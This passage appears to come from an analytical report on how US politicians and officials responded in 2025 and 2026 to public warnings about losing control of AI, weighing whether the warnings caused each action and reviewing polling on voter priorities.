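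In May 2025 Vance told the Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper itself, though he hadn't listened to Douthat's recent interview with Kokotajlo. He didn't say whether news coverage had led him to it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

The administration's AI plan, published that July, was mainly about winning the AI race, although it also recommended research into understanding and controlling AI systems. No public evidence connects either part to Vance's reading. The scenario could even have made him more eager to move fast, since it presents China as a close competitor. Soares expects officials who hear the full argument to take it seriously. Vance apparently did, but he gave no sign of supporting a pause.

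### September 2026 in Washington

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence around 10 September, two days after Coxon's thread. The bill was probably not a response to the thread, because a bill usually takes longer than two days to write and Sanders already held the view behind it. In April he had written, in a Wall Street Journal headline that Currier (2026) reproduces, that AI threatens jobs, equality, democracy "and maybe the human race". The coverage probably brought his bill more attention than it would have had in August. It may also have affected when he announced the bill, though only his staff could confirm that.

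On 15 September Sanders appeared with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, at a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for the country to "pump the brakes" on advanced AI. He cited the worry among people building the technology that they could lose control of it, which had been the main news of the previous week. Most of his argument, though, was about the industry's political donations, an older complaint.

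William Lawrence, a Democrat running for a House seat in Michigan, came closest to Coxon's wording. He cited the recent whistleblowers and said AI companies were "gambling with our lives", which was Coxon's phrase. Common Dreams reports that he wanted a pause on AI models and data centres. But he left out extinction and illustrated the danger with bioweapons, authoritarian governments and a rogue AI hacker that wrecks the economy. Lawrence had won his nomination the month before, partly by campaigning on fears about data centres, so he was using new words from the thread for a position close to the one he already held.

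Trump also noticed the warnings, but called them a hoax. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that he rejected Sanders's proposal, saying America should lead the AI race. The coverage had put the subject on his agenda but had not persuaded him. On 19 September he announced plans for an "AI Force". His long-held view of AI as a contest between nations explains the announcement at least as well as the coverage does.

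Trump also met technology leaders at the White House that month and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH. Of the White House's actions in September, this meeting seems the most likely to have resulted from the warnings, since it dealt with safety and came within weeks of them. But the heads of the biggest AI companies had themselves called for a slower pace, and they could have asked for the meeting without any news coverage. The July hacks had also given the government its own reasons to talk to them.

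Public opinion is unlikely to have been the link, because the administration chose self-regulation when most Americans wanted outside standards. In a Quinnipiac poll in late September, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

Politicians can ignore a large majority if few people base their vote on the issue. The Argument found in June 2026 that about a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. When Ipsos asked Americans in August to name the country's most important problem, AI wasn't among the listed answers. Repeating The Argument's question about top issues would show more about the pressure on Congress than another poll on whether people fear extinction.
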